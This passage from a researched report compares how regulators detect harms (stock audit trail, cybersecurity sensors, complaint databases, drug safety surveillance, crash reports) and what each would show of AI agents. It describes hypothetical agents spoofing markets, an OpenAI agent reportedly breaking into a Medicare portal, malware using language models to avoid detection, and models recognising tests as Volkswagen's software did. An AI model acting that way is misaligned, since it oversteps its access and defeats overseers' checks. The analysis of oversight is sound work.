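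In March 2026 the SEC approved a temporary funding model in which the exchange or other self-regulatory body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third of the charge for each trade. Exchanges may not add a fee that passes their third directly on to brokers. The operator cannot bill brokers under this model after March 2028. The American Securities Association challenged the model in the same appeals court within days of the approval.

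The SEC has also made the system cheaper by relaxing the deadlines for linking records and allowing the operator to delete most data after three years. The budget for 2026 is about $156 million, still almost three times the original estimate. The shorter storage period makes long-running schemes harder to investigate. If the SEC now uncovers a scheme that has been running for six years, the audit trail may hold only the last three years of it, and investigators will have to ask brokers for whatever older records they still have.

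The privacy dispute is about whether the government may collect everyone's trades without suspecting anyone in particular. In *Davidson v. Atkins*, a class action in Texas, investors argue that this is a search without a warrant and that the SEC never had the authority to order it. The court had put the case on hold until July 2026. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the president of the American Securities Association has called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", because it would attract hackers as well as officials.

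The SEC has largely given in to objections about collecting personal data. In 2020 it dropped the requirement to collect individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it also dropped the requirement for Americans' names, addresses and birth years, and in January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the operator to delete personal data already collected. The customer code remains, so analysts can still see that one person is behind a series of suspicious orders, but they have to ask the broker who it is. This slows attribution but leaves detection mostly intact. The exchanges have asked for comments on abolishing the code too, which would do more damage because analysts could no longer connect the same customer's orders at different brokers. The New York Stock Exchange has told the SEC that it needs the code for its own supervision.

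On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the audit trail. Brokers and exchanges would send largely the same data as they do now, but to the SEC or a contractor it chooses, and Congress would fund the system through the SEC's budget. FINRA, Citadel and the exchange operators Nasdaq and Cboe had supported public funding earlier in the year, according to Legis1. The brokers' association SIFMA has welcomed the proposal (Traders Magazine, *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

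The industry would probably still bear much of the cost, because the SEC collects fees on trades to recover its funding from Congress. But Congress would set the budget, and a future majority that disliked the audit trail could underfund it without changing the law.

### What would it show of an AI trading agent?

Suppose an investment firm lets an AI agent trade American shares and tells it to increase profits. After a few weeks the agent discovers that it can move prices by placing large orders and cancelling them. The audit trail would contain each order, with its time, its broker and the firm's customer code. The orders could match FINRA's patterns and trigger an alert, just as a human spoofer's would, because the patterns depend on the orders and not on who or what placed them. The SEC could then get the firm's name from the broker.

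The records would not show why the agent did it. Someone at the firm may have told it to manipulate the market, or it may have arrived at the method on its own while following a harmless instruction. To find out, investigators would need the agent's instructions and logs, which only the firm or the model's provider might have. In Europe, the algorithm code would identify the program within the firm, but not which company's AI model it uses. If agents at 40 firms ran on the same model and sold the same share after misreading the same news story, a supervisor would see 40 customers selling. A trading halt might stop the fall in the price before anyone worked out what the sellers had in common.

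The agent might also do most of its harm outside the market. It could spread a false rumour about a company on social media and then bet against its shares. The audit trail would show the trade but not the rumour, though the trade's timing might be enough to make an analyst suspicious. If an agent broke into a website, as OpenAI's did with the Medicare portal, and never placed an order, the audit trail would contain no record of it.

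## What can cybersecurity agencies see of the networks they protect?

Cybersecurity agencies deal with break-ins like the one at the Medicare portal. The American agency is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and its British counterpart is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). CISA defends the networks of civilian federal agencies and helps companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and waterworks. It can order a civilian federal agency to take security measures, but it needs a power company's consent to put a sensor on the company's network. It therefore sees much more of the government's networks than of anyone else's.

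### Sensors at the gateway

CISA's best-known instrument, EINSTEIN, records traffic at the points where federal networks meet the internet. A DHS briefing published by NITRD (2016), a federal programme for computing research, compares EINSTEIN 1 to the logbook at the entrance of a building, where guests write down their name, the time and whom they are visiting. EINSTEIN 2 compared traffic with descriptions of known attacks, and EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated could also block traffic. CISA retired these two in 2024, leaving EINSTEIN 1. The agency describes it as a common baseline and warns against using it as the only or main way of detecting intrusions.

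Each entry in this logbook, called a flow record, contains the addresses of the two computers, the time and the amount of data, but not the content. If a payroll server that normally sends 50 megabytes a day to a bank sends 40 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address at three in the morning, an analyst can see that in the records. She can't tell from them whether a thief is copying the payroll or a technician has set up a new backup, so she has to ask the agency.

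Once somebody has identified an attacker's server, CISA can also search old flow records for every agency that has exchanged data with it.

### Known attacks and unusual behaviour

Software can look for attacks in two ways. It can check data against signatures, which are descriptions of things already known to be malicious, such as the address of a criminal's server or a sequence of bytes from a virus. Or it can learn what is normal on a network and flag anything unusual.

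A good signature causes few false alarms and identifies the attack. But analysts can't write a signature until someone has discovered the attack, and the attacker can move to a new server the next day. Encryption hides the content of most traffic from a sensor at the gateway, so signatures that depend on content often have nothing to match. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, argues that known signatures are no longer enough on their own, because attackers change their servers quickly and write custom programs that exist only in a computer's memory. He runs the consulting arm of Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, and recommends software that flags departures from a baseline of normal activity.

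Such software can catch an attack nobody has seen before, but it also raises many false alarms. Suppose an agency has 10,000 computers and attackers are on two of them. The software catches both, but each day it also flags 1% of the healthy computers, so it raises about 100 false alarms for two real ones. If each alert takes half an hour to check, the agency needs six or seven analysts who do nothing else. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses the network's own administration tools may not look unusual.

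### Sensors inside the network

DHS set up the Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) programme in 2012. Its tools list the devices and software on federal agencies' networks and check them for insecure settings and known weaknesses. When a flaw in a widely used program becomes public, CISA can look up which agencies still run that program instead of writing to each of them.

How well this works depends on how complete and accurate the list is. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that CDM was meeting two of its four goals and partly meeting the other two. Of the 23 large agencies GAO surveyed, 22 said the programme had helped them reduce known weaknesses and insecure settings. But GAO also told DHS to improve the quality of the data and issue new guidance on tracking systems in the cloud. A server missing from the list probably isn't being updated either, so gaps in the data are likely to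 hide some of the most vulnerable machines.

CDM has also paid for endpoint detection and response, software that detects intruders more directly by running on each computer and recording which programs start, which files they change and which addresses they contact. It can detect activity that encryption hides from a sensor at the gateway, because the computer has to decrypt data before using it. The programme's manager has said that CDM has finished helping agencies install this software, according to MeriTalk's *CISA's CDM Chief Cites Major Progress in EDR Deployment*.

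Outside government, CISA depends on operators to volunteer. Its CyberSentry programme places sensors on the networks of infrastructure operators, covering both office computers and the systems that control machinery. The operator pays nothing, but CISA (2023) was looking for only a limited number of participants, chosen for their importance and the attackers they face. CISA's analysts search the data for threats they know from other work, including on government networks. If they find a threat, they tell the operator and help fix it. In one case from CISA's *CyberSentry Program Launches Webpage*, the sensors detected an attacker copying information out of a network, and the operator isolated the infected machines the same evening.

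The sensors are useful only if people analyse the data. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government research centre, reviewed CyberSentry data for CISA until their contract expired on 20 July 2025. Two days later, the laboratory's programme head told Congress that the sensors were still collecting data but the analysts had been forced to stop reviewing it, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

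### Watching from outside

An agency can also learn a good deal about a network without having access to it. CISA scans the internet-facing systems of organisations that have signed up. Its software contacts each address, notes which programs respond and checks them for known weaknesses. CISA's study of the results from 2022 to 2024 covered 7,791 infrastructure organisations (Smith, 2025, *New CISA Report Reveals Improved Cybersecurity Across CI Sector*). These scans show where an attacker could get in, but they don't show whether one already has.

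Scans can also come too late. Kutscher estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting a weakness on average seven days before the software's maker released a fix. A scanner that looks for published weaknesses can't find the weakness during that time.

The NCSC has begun to contact organisations that never signed up. Its contractor, Netcraft, scans the British internet for weaknesses and then tries to reach whoever runs the affected system, according to the company's own report, *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026). The right person can be hard to find, because an internet address often identifies only the company that rents out the connection.

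Protective DNS, another NCSC service, blocks lookups of known malicious sites. Before almost every visit to a website, the user's computer looks up the site's name, such as example.com, in a directory called the Domain Name System (DNS) to find its numerical address. The NCSC's version of the directory first checks the name against a list of malicious sites and withholds the address if it finds a match. This protects the user, and repeated lookups of a criminal's server are a clue that the computer may be infected. But a lookup reveals only the site's name, and a malicious program that already has the numerical address doesn't need to look it up.

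For its Early Warning service, the NCSC asks organisations to register their internet addresses and domain names. It compares these with reports of malicious activity from many sources. If investigators take over a criminal's server and find that a hospital's computer has been contacting it, the NCSC notifies the hospital, even though it has no sensor there.

Drawing on the NCSC's 2025 review, HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security Agency Says* reports that Early Warning had 13,178 members and sent 316,343 alerts, about 24 per member. Protective DNS covered more than 13,000 schools. The NCSC also had 1.2 million phishing campaigns removed, half of them within an hour. These numbers measure activity rather than accuracy, since an alert may concern a real intrusion or an unexploited weakness, or may be a false alarm.

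### Why EINSTEIN missed SolarWinds

The hardest test of the American sensors came in 2020. Attackers whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service had broken into SolarWinds, a Texas software company, and hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, its network management program. Starting in March 2020, up to 18,000 customers installed the infected updates. The attackers used this access to go further into the networks of about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, including DHS, which ran EINSTEIN.

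The private security firm FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, discovered the operation in December 2020, more than eight months after the first infected updates. Its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone for logging in to an employee's account, and the employee told them it wasn't his. They then traced the intrusion to Orion.

EINSTEIN missed the attack mainly because it checked traffic against signatures of known threats, and nobody had yet identified the attackers' servers. The malicious code arrived in an official update with SolarWinds' valid digital signature, so agencies had good reason to install it. It then stayed inactive for up to two weeks and disguised its messages as the program's normal communication with SolarWinds. Even a system that flagged unusual behaviour might have had trouble detecting it, because network management software routinely contacts many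 machines. FireEye was alerted by a change to a user account inside its own network, which a sensor at the gateway would not have recognised as suspicious.

EINSTEIN was more useful once the attackers' servers were known. It helped confirm to several agencies that they were victims, according to Federal News Network's *How CISA limited the impact of the SolarWinds attack*. MeriTalk reported that when the programme was criticised in the Senate, CISA's acting director Brandon Wales defended its value and wanted to improve it rather than scrap it. EINSTEIN worked as designed, but a government that relied on it to discover a new kind of attack would have waited until a private company found the attack first.

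### Who notices an intrusion first?

SolarWinds was an unusually skilful operation, so it is a poor guide to ordinary cases. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) summarises the firm's 2025 investigations and gives separate results for ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand money.

| Who noticed first | All investigations | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or systems | 52% | 41% |
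| Another organisation | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker told the victim | 14% | 44% |

Victims are getting better at detecting intrusions themselves, but only 43% of organisations did so in 2024. Almost half heard from someone else. That could be a security company or business partner as well as a public authority, so government sensors can have provided the first warning in at most a third of cases.

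In the intrusions Mandiant investigated, the median time from the start of an intrusion to its discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans used false identities to get hired as remote IT staff. Part of the difference comes from motive, since extortionists have to reveal themselves to get paid and spies don't. Mandiant can count only intrusions that were discovered, mostly at organisations that could afford to hire it, so the median for all intrusions is probably longer. The figure also covers only the time until the victim finds out, and CISA may hear about the case later or not at all.

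Intruders can go undetected for longer than their victims keep logs. Attackers using a program called BRICKSTORM remained undetected for 393 days on average, often on routers and similar devices that can't run endpoint security software. Many companies keep their logs for 90 days. If one of them discovers an intrusion on day 393, it has lost the records from the first 303 days, including those that would show how the attacker got in.

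Other attackers now move too fast for a warning from outside. Some groups specialise in breaking into a network and then hand the access to another group, which steals or locks the data. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. An agency that receives an alert, identifies the victim and telephones the next morning can't prevent the handover, although it may still limit the damage.

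### Fewer people at CISA

By June 2025, CISA had lost about 1,000 employees to the Trump administration's cuts (Geller, 2025, *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*). At the end of March 2026, it had fewer staff than the reduced number the administration proposes to fund for fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026).

CISA has since started to rebuild. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, announced plans to hire 300 people, and in September about 250 candidates were waiting for security clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). If they all start, they will replace about a quarter of those who left. Nobody outside the agency seems to know how much its ability to detect intrusions has suffered. In August, several Democratic members of Congress asked GAO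 to find out (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*).

The administration wants to give CISA $2.49 billion in 2027, 13% less than in 2025. That includes $325 million for work on weapons of mass destruction that CISA would take over from another office. Excluding that money, CISA's budget would fall by about a quarter from 2025. The proposal would fund the equivalent of 2,528 full-time staff, down from 3,294, and assigns 954 of them to cybersecurity.

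The proposal would also shift money between CISA's monitoring tools. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would cut CyberSentry by 75% and the system that combines CISA's threat data by 55%, while giving CDM $66 million more for purchases. CISA says that better technology allows it to spend less on CyberSentry. The programme behind EINSTEIN would receive no operating money, according to AFCEA, an association for military and government technology. Its logging may continue, because CISA had planned since 2023 to move much of the programme's infrastructure and analysis to a newer system. If Congress agrees to the proposal, CISA will see more of the inside of federal agencies and probably less of private infrastructure.

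The work is likely to grow. In November 2026 the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, because attackers can use AI to find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also reports that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

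### What would the sensors show of an AI agent?

If an AI agent broke into an American health agency's statistics website, as OpenAI's did with the Medicare portal, EINSTEIN 1 would record a connection from a computer in a data centre to the agency's web server. Thousands of other computers connect to that server every day, so the entry would stand out only if the agent downloaded an unusual amount of data or came back unusually often. The requests would be encrypted, and even when decrypted, most would look like those of any visitor with a browser.

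Endpoint software on the web server would have a better chance. If the agent left a test file behind, as OpenAI's did, the software could flag that the web server had created a file in an odd place.

Neither instrument would show which AI model was responsible, or whether one was involved at all. A person or an ordinary script could have sent the same requests. Each request arrives with an IP address and usually a line of text naming the browser, but the sender can write anything in that line. The address might belong to a cloud company that rents computers to thousands of customers. CISA would then have to ask the company which customer had used the machine, and ask that customer what had been running on it.

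Sensors can detect some uses of AI when the traffic goes from the protected network to an AI service. Mandiant has found malicious programs that query a language model while running, to help them avoid detection. Protective DNS could record an infected computer looking up the AI service's address. That would be a useful clue in an office where nobody uses AI, but it would be lost among legitimate requests in one where everyone uses chatbots. Another program, QUIETVAULT, used an AI tool already installed on the victim's computer to search for passwords and similar secrets. To detect this, endpoint software would have to recognize that an attacker was now controlling the tool.

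Incidents are even harder to detect when the agent is authorized to use the network. If a benefits office gives an agent an employee's account and asks it to remove duplicate records, the agent might delete 5,000 genuine ones. CDM could list the agent among the office's software, and endpoint software could record every deletion. But both would show an approved program using a valid account to do roughly what it was installed to do. Only someone who knew which records were duplicates could see the mistake.

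Many AI incidents involve no intrusion. If the same office's chatbot tells disabled people that they don't qualify for a payment they're entitled to, the network is working normally, so nothing would trigger an alert from CISA's sensors. The office would probably find out when somebody complained.

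## What do regulators that rely on complaints and company reports learn, and how late?

When a benefits office's chatbot wrongly turns people away, only a few of them are likely to complain. Suppose it turns away 1,000 people this way, half of them realise that something is wrong, 40% of those blame the chatbot, and 5% of those complain. The office then receives ten complaints. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues call systems that collect such reports "passive monitoring", whether reporting is voluntary or required by law.

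### Millions of reports and 40 lawsuits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main American consumer protection agency. Its database, Consumer Sentinel, holds reports about fraud, identity theft and unwanted calls. The reports come from the agency's own websites and telephone lines and from nearly 180 other sources, including state authorities and companies. According to the FTC's *Annual Performance Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, the database grew by 9.3 million reports in the year to September 2025, and the agency filed 40 complaints in federal court.

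The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* assumes 583 full-time staff for consumer protection. If they divided all the reports among themselves, each would have to read about 16,000 a year, or 64 per working day. Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Submits Budget Request for FY 2027* (2026) points out that Congress funded only 1,100 positions across the whole agency for 2026, 83 fewer than the budget assumes, so the actual number of consumer protection staff may be lower. The agency therefore doesn't try to settle individual disputes. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) explains that law enforcement agencies search the database for trends and for companies worth investigating.

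In 2025, 90% of the FTC's consumer protection cases targeted a company that consumers had already reported. The FTC's *Data Quality Appendix* (2026) explains that staff calculate this figure by searching the complaint database for the company named in each case the agency has filed. A company with millions of customers will probably appear there whatever the case is about, so the figure doesn't show how many cases began with complaints. The agency says that its complaint tools help to start many investigations, but it doesn't say how many.

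Most fraud victims never complain to a regulator. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Consumers reported losing just over $12 billion to fraud in 2024, but the FTC estimates that the true figure could be as high as $195.9 billion, about 16 times as much. Fraud suits a complaint system better than many other harms do, because most victims eventually notice that their money is gone.

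Complaints about AI already reach the database. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* draws on complaints, obtained through a freedom of information request, in which users of OpenAI's ChatGPT described mental health problems. FedScoop reported other complaints that AI systems had made antisemitic remarks or joked about sexually assaulting children, but it had not verified the claims. An investigator would need the conversations to check them, and only the user and the company are likely to have those.

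### Europe's duty to answer

European data protection authorities, by contrast, must handle every complaint and investigate it to an appropriate extent under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. PPC Land's *EDPB presses EU for data sharing law as AI complaints strain regulators* (2026) cites a July 2024 European Commission report that they receive more than 100,000 complaints a year and had opened over 20,000 investigations on their own initiative since the law took effect in May 2018. That is roughly 3,200 investigations a year, or one for every 30 complaints. This probably overstates how much the authorities find for themselves, since an investigation without a formal complaint may still have started with a newspaper article.

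European authorities received an average of 443 reports of personal data breaches a day in 2025, 22% more than the year before, according to Digital Watch's *GDPR violation reports surge across Europe in 2025, study finds* (2026). Under the GDPR, companies must report a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If a company takes 14 days to discover an intruder, the median in Mandiant's investigations, it can report the breach on day 17 and still meet the deadline.

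AI is now also adding to the number of complaints because people use language models to write them. Contacts to the Irish authority rose by 45% in 2025 and were 60% above the 2024 level in early 2026. The Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026) attributes much of the rise to this use. The data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 in 2024, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* (2026). Only 133 were admissible, 23% more than in 2024. Its staff therefore sorted through about 20 complaints for each admissible one, up from about five the year before.

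Writing a complaint used to take some effort, which discouraged people with good cases as well as bad ones. So the increase may include real problems that authorities would otherwise have missed. But more complaints can also leave authorities less time for investigations they start themselves. The EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) found in *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement* that authorities short of resources often have to put complaints ahead of their other tasks.

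### Side effects that doctors report

Medicines allow a more direct comparison, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a reporting system and can also search health records. It needs both because trials before approval often include only a few thousand patients. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 20,000, the trials will probably miss it.

Once the drug is on sale, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects voluntarily. Manufacturers have to report the cases they learn of, within 15 days if the reaction is serious and not already on the label. An analyst can't calculate the risk from these reports, since she doesn't know how many patients took the drug or how many reactions went unreported. She can, however, check whether one reaction accounts for an unusually large share of the drug's reports. Suppose the database contains the following:

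| | Reports of liver failure | All reports |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | 30 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 200,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides one share by the other:

(30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 200,000) = 3% ÷ 0.5% = 6

Liver failure is six times as common in reports about the new drug as in reports about other drugs. This is a good reason to read the 30 reports, but it doesn't mean the drug multiplies the risk of liver failure by six.

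Evans, Waller and Davis described this method in 2001. They counted a result as a signal if the ratio was at least 2, there were at least three cases, and a statistical test suggested it was unlikely to be chance. They found 481 signals for 15 new drugs in Britain. About 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, and 13% probably came from the illness the drug was treating. The remaining 17%, or 80 signals, needed further investigation.

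The ratio works even if most cases go unreported, as long as people report all reactions at the same rate. If doctors reported only one in ten of the cases in the table, both shares would stay the same. The ratio can mislead when people report some reactions more often than others. Suppose a television programme about nausea prompts 1,000 more reports about the new drug. Liver failure now accounts for 30 reports out of 2,000, and the ratio falls to 3, although the drug is as dangerous as before.

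Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had estimated the percentage of drug side effects that go unreported. The median was 94%, so in a typical study the authorities received reports of six cases in 100. In some studies of general practice, doctors reported serious reactions more often than other reactions, but a median of 80% of serious reactions still went unreported there, compared with 95% in hospitals. Reporting may have improved in the 20 years since the review.

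A few reports can still be enough to prompt action if the harm is rare and striking. In July 1999, American health authorities recommended suspending RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, after 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants. The vaccine had been on the market for less than a year. Later studies estimated the risk at about one in 10,000.

The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for more than five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The decisive evidence came from a clinical trial. A drug can make a common illness much more common without any single case looking suspicious. When a 65-year-old has a heart attack, his doctor has many more likely explanations than a painkiller and little reason to file a report. An FDA scientist and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 additional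 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

### Sending the question to the data

In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to build a system that could search the health data of 100 million people. In the resulting system, Sentinel, insurers and hospital groups keep their own data. Each stores a copy of its records in a common format, so that a prescription or hospital stay is recorded the same way everywhere. When the FDA has a question, such as whether patients who start drug A bleed more often than those who start drug B, a coordinating centre in Boston sends every participant the same program to run on its own computers.

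The organizations that hold the records generally share only totals. One insurer might find 40 serious bleeds among 20,000 new users of drug A, and another might find 90 among 40,000. The combined rate is 130 in 60,000, or about 0.22%, which the FDA can compare with the rate for drug B. Actual analyses also have to account for differences in age and health between the two groups of users. Unlike the stock market's audit trail, the system doesn't put everyone's records in one place where a hacker could steal them.

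Dabigatran, a blood thinner that the FDA approved in October 2010, was an early test of Sentinel's pilot programme. Doctors reported many cases of serious, sometimes fatal, bleeding, and the agency announced a review in December 2011. In November 2012 it published results from insurers' data, which showed that new users of dabigatran did not seem to bleed more often than new users of warfarin, an older drug. Doctors had probably been quicker to report bleeding from a new drug than from one whose risks they had known for decades.

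The answer took 11 months and was incomplete. In 2014 the FDA published a larger study, with better methods, of more than 134,000 patients in Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. It found that dabigatran caused fewer strokes, brain bleeds and deaths than warfarin, but more cases of serious bleeding in the stomach and intestines.

The pilot also found that RotaTeq, a later vaccine against the same virus as RotaShield, caused about 1.5 additional bowel obstructions per 100,000 infants after the first dose. This risk would be hard to estimate from voluntary reports. The FDA changed the vaccine's label in 2013, seven years after approving it.

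A simple count with an existing program can take a few weeks, while a careful comparison takes many months or years. Insurance records also take months to become complete. Maro and colleagues (2023) reported that the FDA had used Sentinel to examine 133 safety concerns between 2016 and 2021 and had reached a decision on 54 of them. The agency had also decided 197 times that Sentinel could not answer a question well enough, most often for questions about harm to a pregnancy or an unborn child.

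### What complaints catch that records miss

Sentinel can detect a harm only if it appears in the records, and usually only if someone has thought to look for it. Patients taking the asthma drug montelukast, and parents of children taking it, had reported nightmares, agitation and suicidal thoughts. An FDA study using Sentinel found no increase in hospital treatment for depression or self-harm compared with another asthma drug. But children rarely go to hospital for nightmares, so the nightmares may not appear in insurers' records. In 2020 the FDA still gave the drug its most prominent type of warning, partly because of the individual reports.

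A complaint form with a free-text box can capture harms that nobody had thought to measure. The FTC, for example, received complaints of emotional distress involving ChatGPT without having to monitor for it. Such a form also costs regulators little, because the public finds and reports the harms.

People will even report their own mistakes if they have the right incentives. American pilots can report near misses to a system run by NASA instead of to the aviation regulator. Gailmard and colleagues explain that pilots who report get some protection from penalties such as licence suspension. The authorities therefore learn things that pilots might otherwise keep quiet.

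### Car crashes and incomplete reports

The American car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), collects complaints from owners and reports from manufacturers. In 2007 one of its officials proposed investigating why airbags in certain General Motors cars had not inflated in crashes. He had 29 complaints and reports of four fatal crashes, but a panel at the agency decided that there was no clear trend. The cause was an ignition switch that could slip out of position and turn off both the engine and the airbags. General Motors did not begin recalling the cars until February 2014, more than six years after the proposal, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

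For automated driving, the agency wanted reports much faster. In June 2021 it ordered companies to report certain crashes if an automated system had been in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The order covered both self-driving cars and cars that steer and brake while the driver supervises. Companies had to report serious crashes within one day of learning about them.

In June 2025 NHTSA extended the deadline to five days. It also stopped requiring reports of crashes of driver-supervised cars if the only consequence was a towed vehicle. The four extra days make little difference to an analyst looking for a pattern over several months, but they matter more if thousands of cars are running the same faulty software and it could cause another crash the next day.

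A fast report can also leave out the most important fact. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. NHTSA learned of the crash on time, but Cruise left the dragging out of its reports, so the agency did not learn from them what the software had done wrong. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty.

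The number of reports doesn't show which system is safest. Some manufacturers' cars send data automatically after a crash, while other manufacturers may not learn of a crash until a customer complains. The reports also don't include the total distance driven.

### How Volkswagen passed the test

For years, neither complaints nor official tests revealed that Volkswagen diesel cars in the United States were exceeding emissions limits. From late 2008, the company sold the cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is driven on rollers in a laboratory. The software ran the emissions controls properly during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

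Owners had no reason to complain, because the cars drove well and nitrogen oxides are invisible at these concentrations. People living near busy roads breathed in a little more pollution but could not trace it to a particular make of car.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure how clean diesel cars in the United States were in everyday driving. In 2013 the engineers fitted measuring equipment to two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen produced 15 to 35 times the emissions limit and the other 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly complied. California's air regulator tested the same Volkswagens in its laboratory, and both passed.

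The researchers published their results in May 2014 without knowing that Volkswagen had cheated. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars that December, but California's regulator tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after the authorities threatened not to approve its diesel models for the next year. That was 16 months after the researchers' report and almost seven years after the first cars went on sale.

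The regulators had instruments, a clear legal limit and the power to keep the cars off the market, but they tested the cars in a setting that the software could detect. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested, so a supervisor that relied on a standard test could make the same mistake.

### AI harms with and without a complainant

Complaints work best for AI harms that a person can see and connect to a product. If someone uses AI to make a fake nude picture of a woman and posts it online, she can find the picture and name the website. The FTC has been setting up a system for reporting websites that fail to remove such images. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself, his parents may find the conversation on his phone.

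A regulator could also use the proportional reporting ratio for chatbots. If self-harm appeared in 3% of the complaints about one chatbot and 0.5% of those about the others, the ratio would again be 6. The regulator could calculate this without knowing how many people used each product. But people who complain would have to name the product and, ideally, the version, and someone who talks to a shop's chatbot usually doesn't know whose model it runs on.

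Harm is harder to trace to an AI system when the victim doesn't know one was involved. A man who loses $5,000 to a caller imitating his daughter's voice may not know whether the caller used AI, let alone which company's. He would probably report a scam, and his complaint would not help anyone find the voice-cloning service.

People are unlikely to complain about an error they can't recognise. Workado advertised a program that it said identified AI-written text with 98% accuracy. According to the FTC, the program was 53% accurate in independent tests. A teacher who used it to check essays would have had no way of telling which answers were wrong.

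Complaints are also a poor way to discover small increases in common problems. If a medical chatbot leads one user in 5,000 to see a doctor too late, each case looks like ordinary bad luck, as the heart attacks of Vioxx patients did. To detect the increase, someone would have to compare the health of people who use the chatbot with that of similar people who don't. The quickest way to check whether a hiring tool marks down certain surnames may be to submit identical CVs under different names.

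## Who has discovered AI incidents so far?

Outsiders discovered most of the AI incidents that the public knows about. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. Internal monitoring detected only 24 of them (5%), and the other 456 came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases. The study doesn't give a separate figure for regulators, so only the individual cases can show whether a regulator was ever the first to discover an incident.

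### Why the 5% is probably too low

The 480 incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports. If a company finds a fault in its own chatbot and quietly repairs it, the fault will probably never appear in the database. Suppose companies discover 1,000 failures and 24 become public, while outsiders discover 500 and 456 become public. Companies would then be credited with 5% of the incidents in the database, although they had discovered two thirds of all the failures. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias, but nobody knows how large it is.

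They also removed more than half of the 1,123 incidents that had passed a first screening, including malicious misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes. This made the sample more uniform, but AI companies watch for misuse more closely than for many other problems. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its Claude models to break into companies and government agencies. The sample would exclude this case as malicious misuse, even though Anthropic discovered it through its own monitoring.

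The study's other main result needs even more caution. Mumtaz and colleagues used software to search the incident reports for signs that the organisation had followed various rules, including the AI Act's requirement to monitor a high-risk system after its release. They classified 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents (87.5%) as at least partly compliant with that requirement, compared with about 24 of the other 456 (5.3%).

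But the software judged compliance partly by how the incident came to light. An incident that internal monitoring had detected therefore counted as evidence of monitoring, so the coding created part of the difference. The only other evidence was keywords, and a news article about a chatbot insulting customers rarely mentions how the company monitors it. Many of the incidents also happened before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, so the figures can't show how many companies broke the law.

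The results were very different in a study of AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025), which Sidhu and colleagues cite. People reported 38.3% of those incidents, which leaves 61.7% for automated monitors. A production incident at a cloud company is typically an outage, a slow response or an error message, all of which software can easily detect. But a monitor that measures response times won't detect bad legal advice from a chatbot that responds quickly.

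The two percentages therefore describe different events. Companies could themselves discover well over 5% of harmful AI behaviour, but the cloud figure is little reason to expect 62%.

### The Medicare break-in, hour by hour

The Medicare case is unusual because the public can follow almost every step of its discovery. Most of this timeline comes from the tabled documents, as summarised by Information Age. The dates of the calls to the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber-intelligence agency) and OpenAI come from the Guardian's reporting, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). All times are for eastern Australia.

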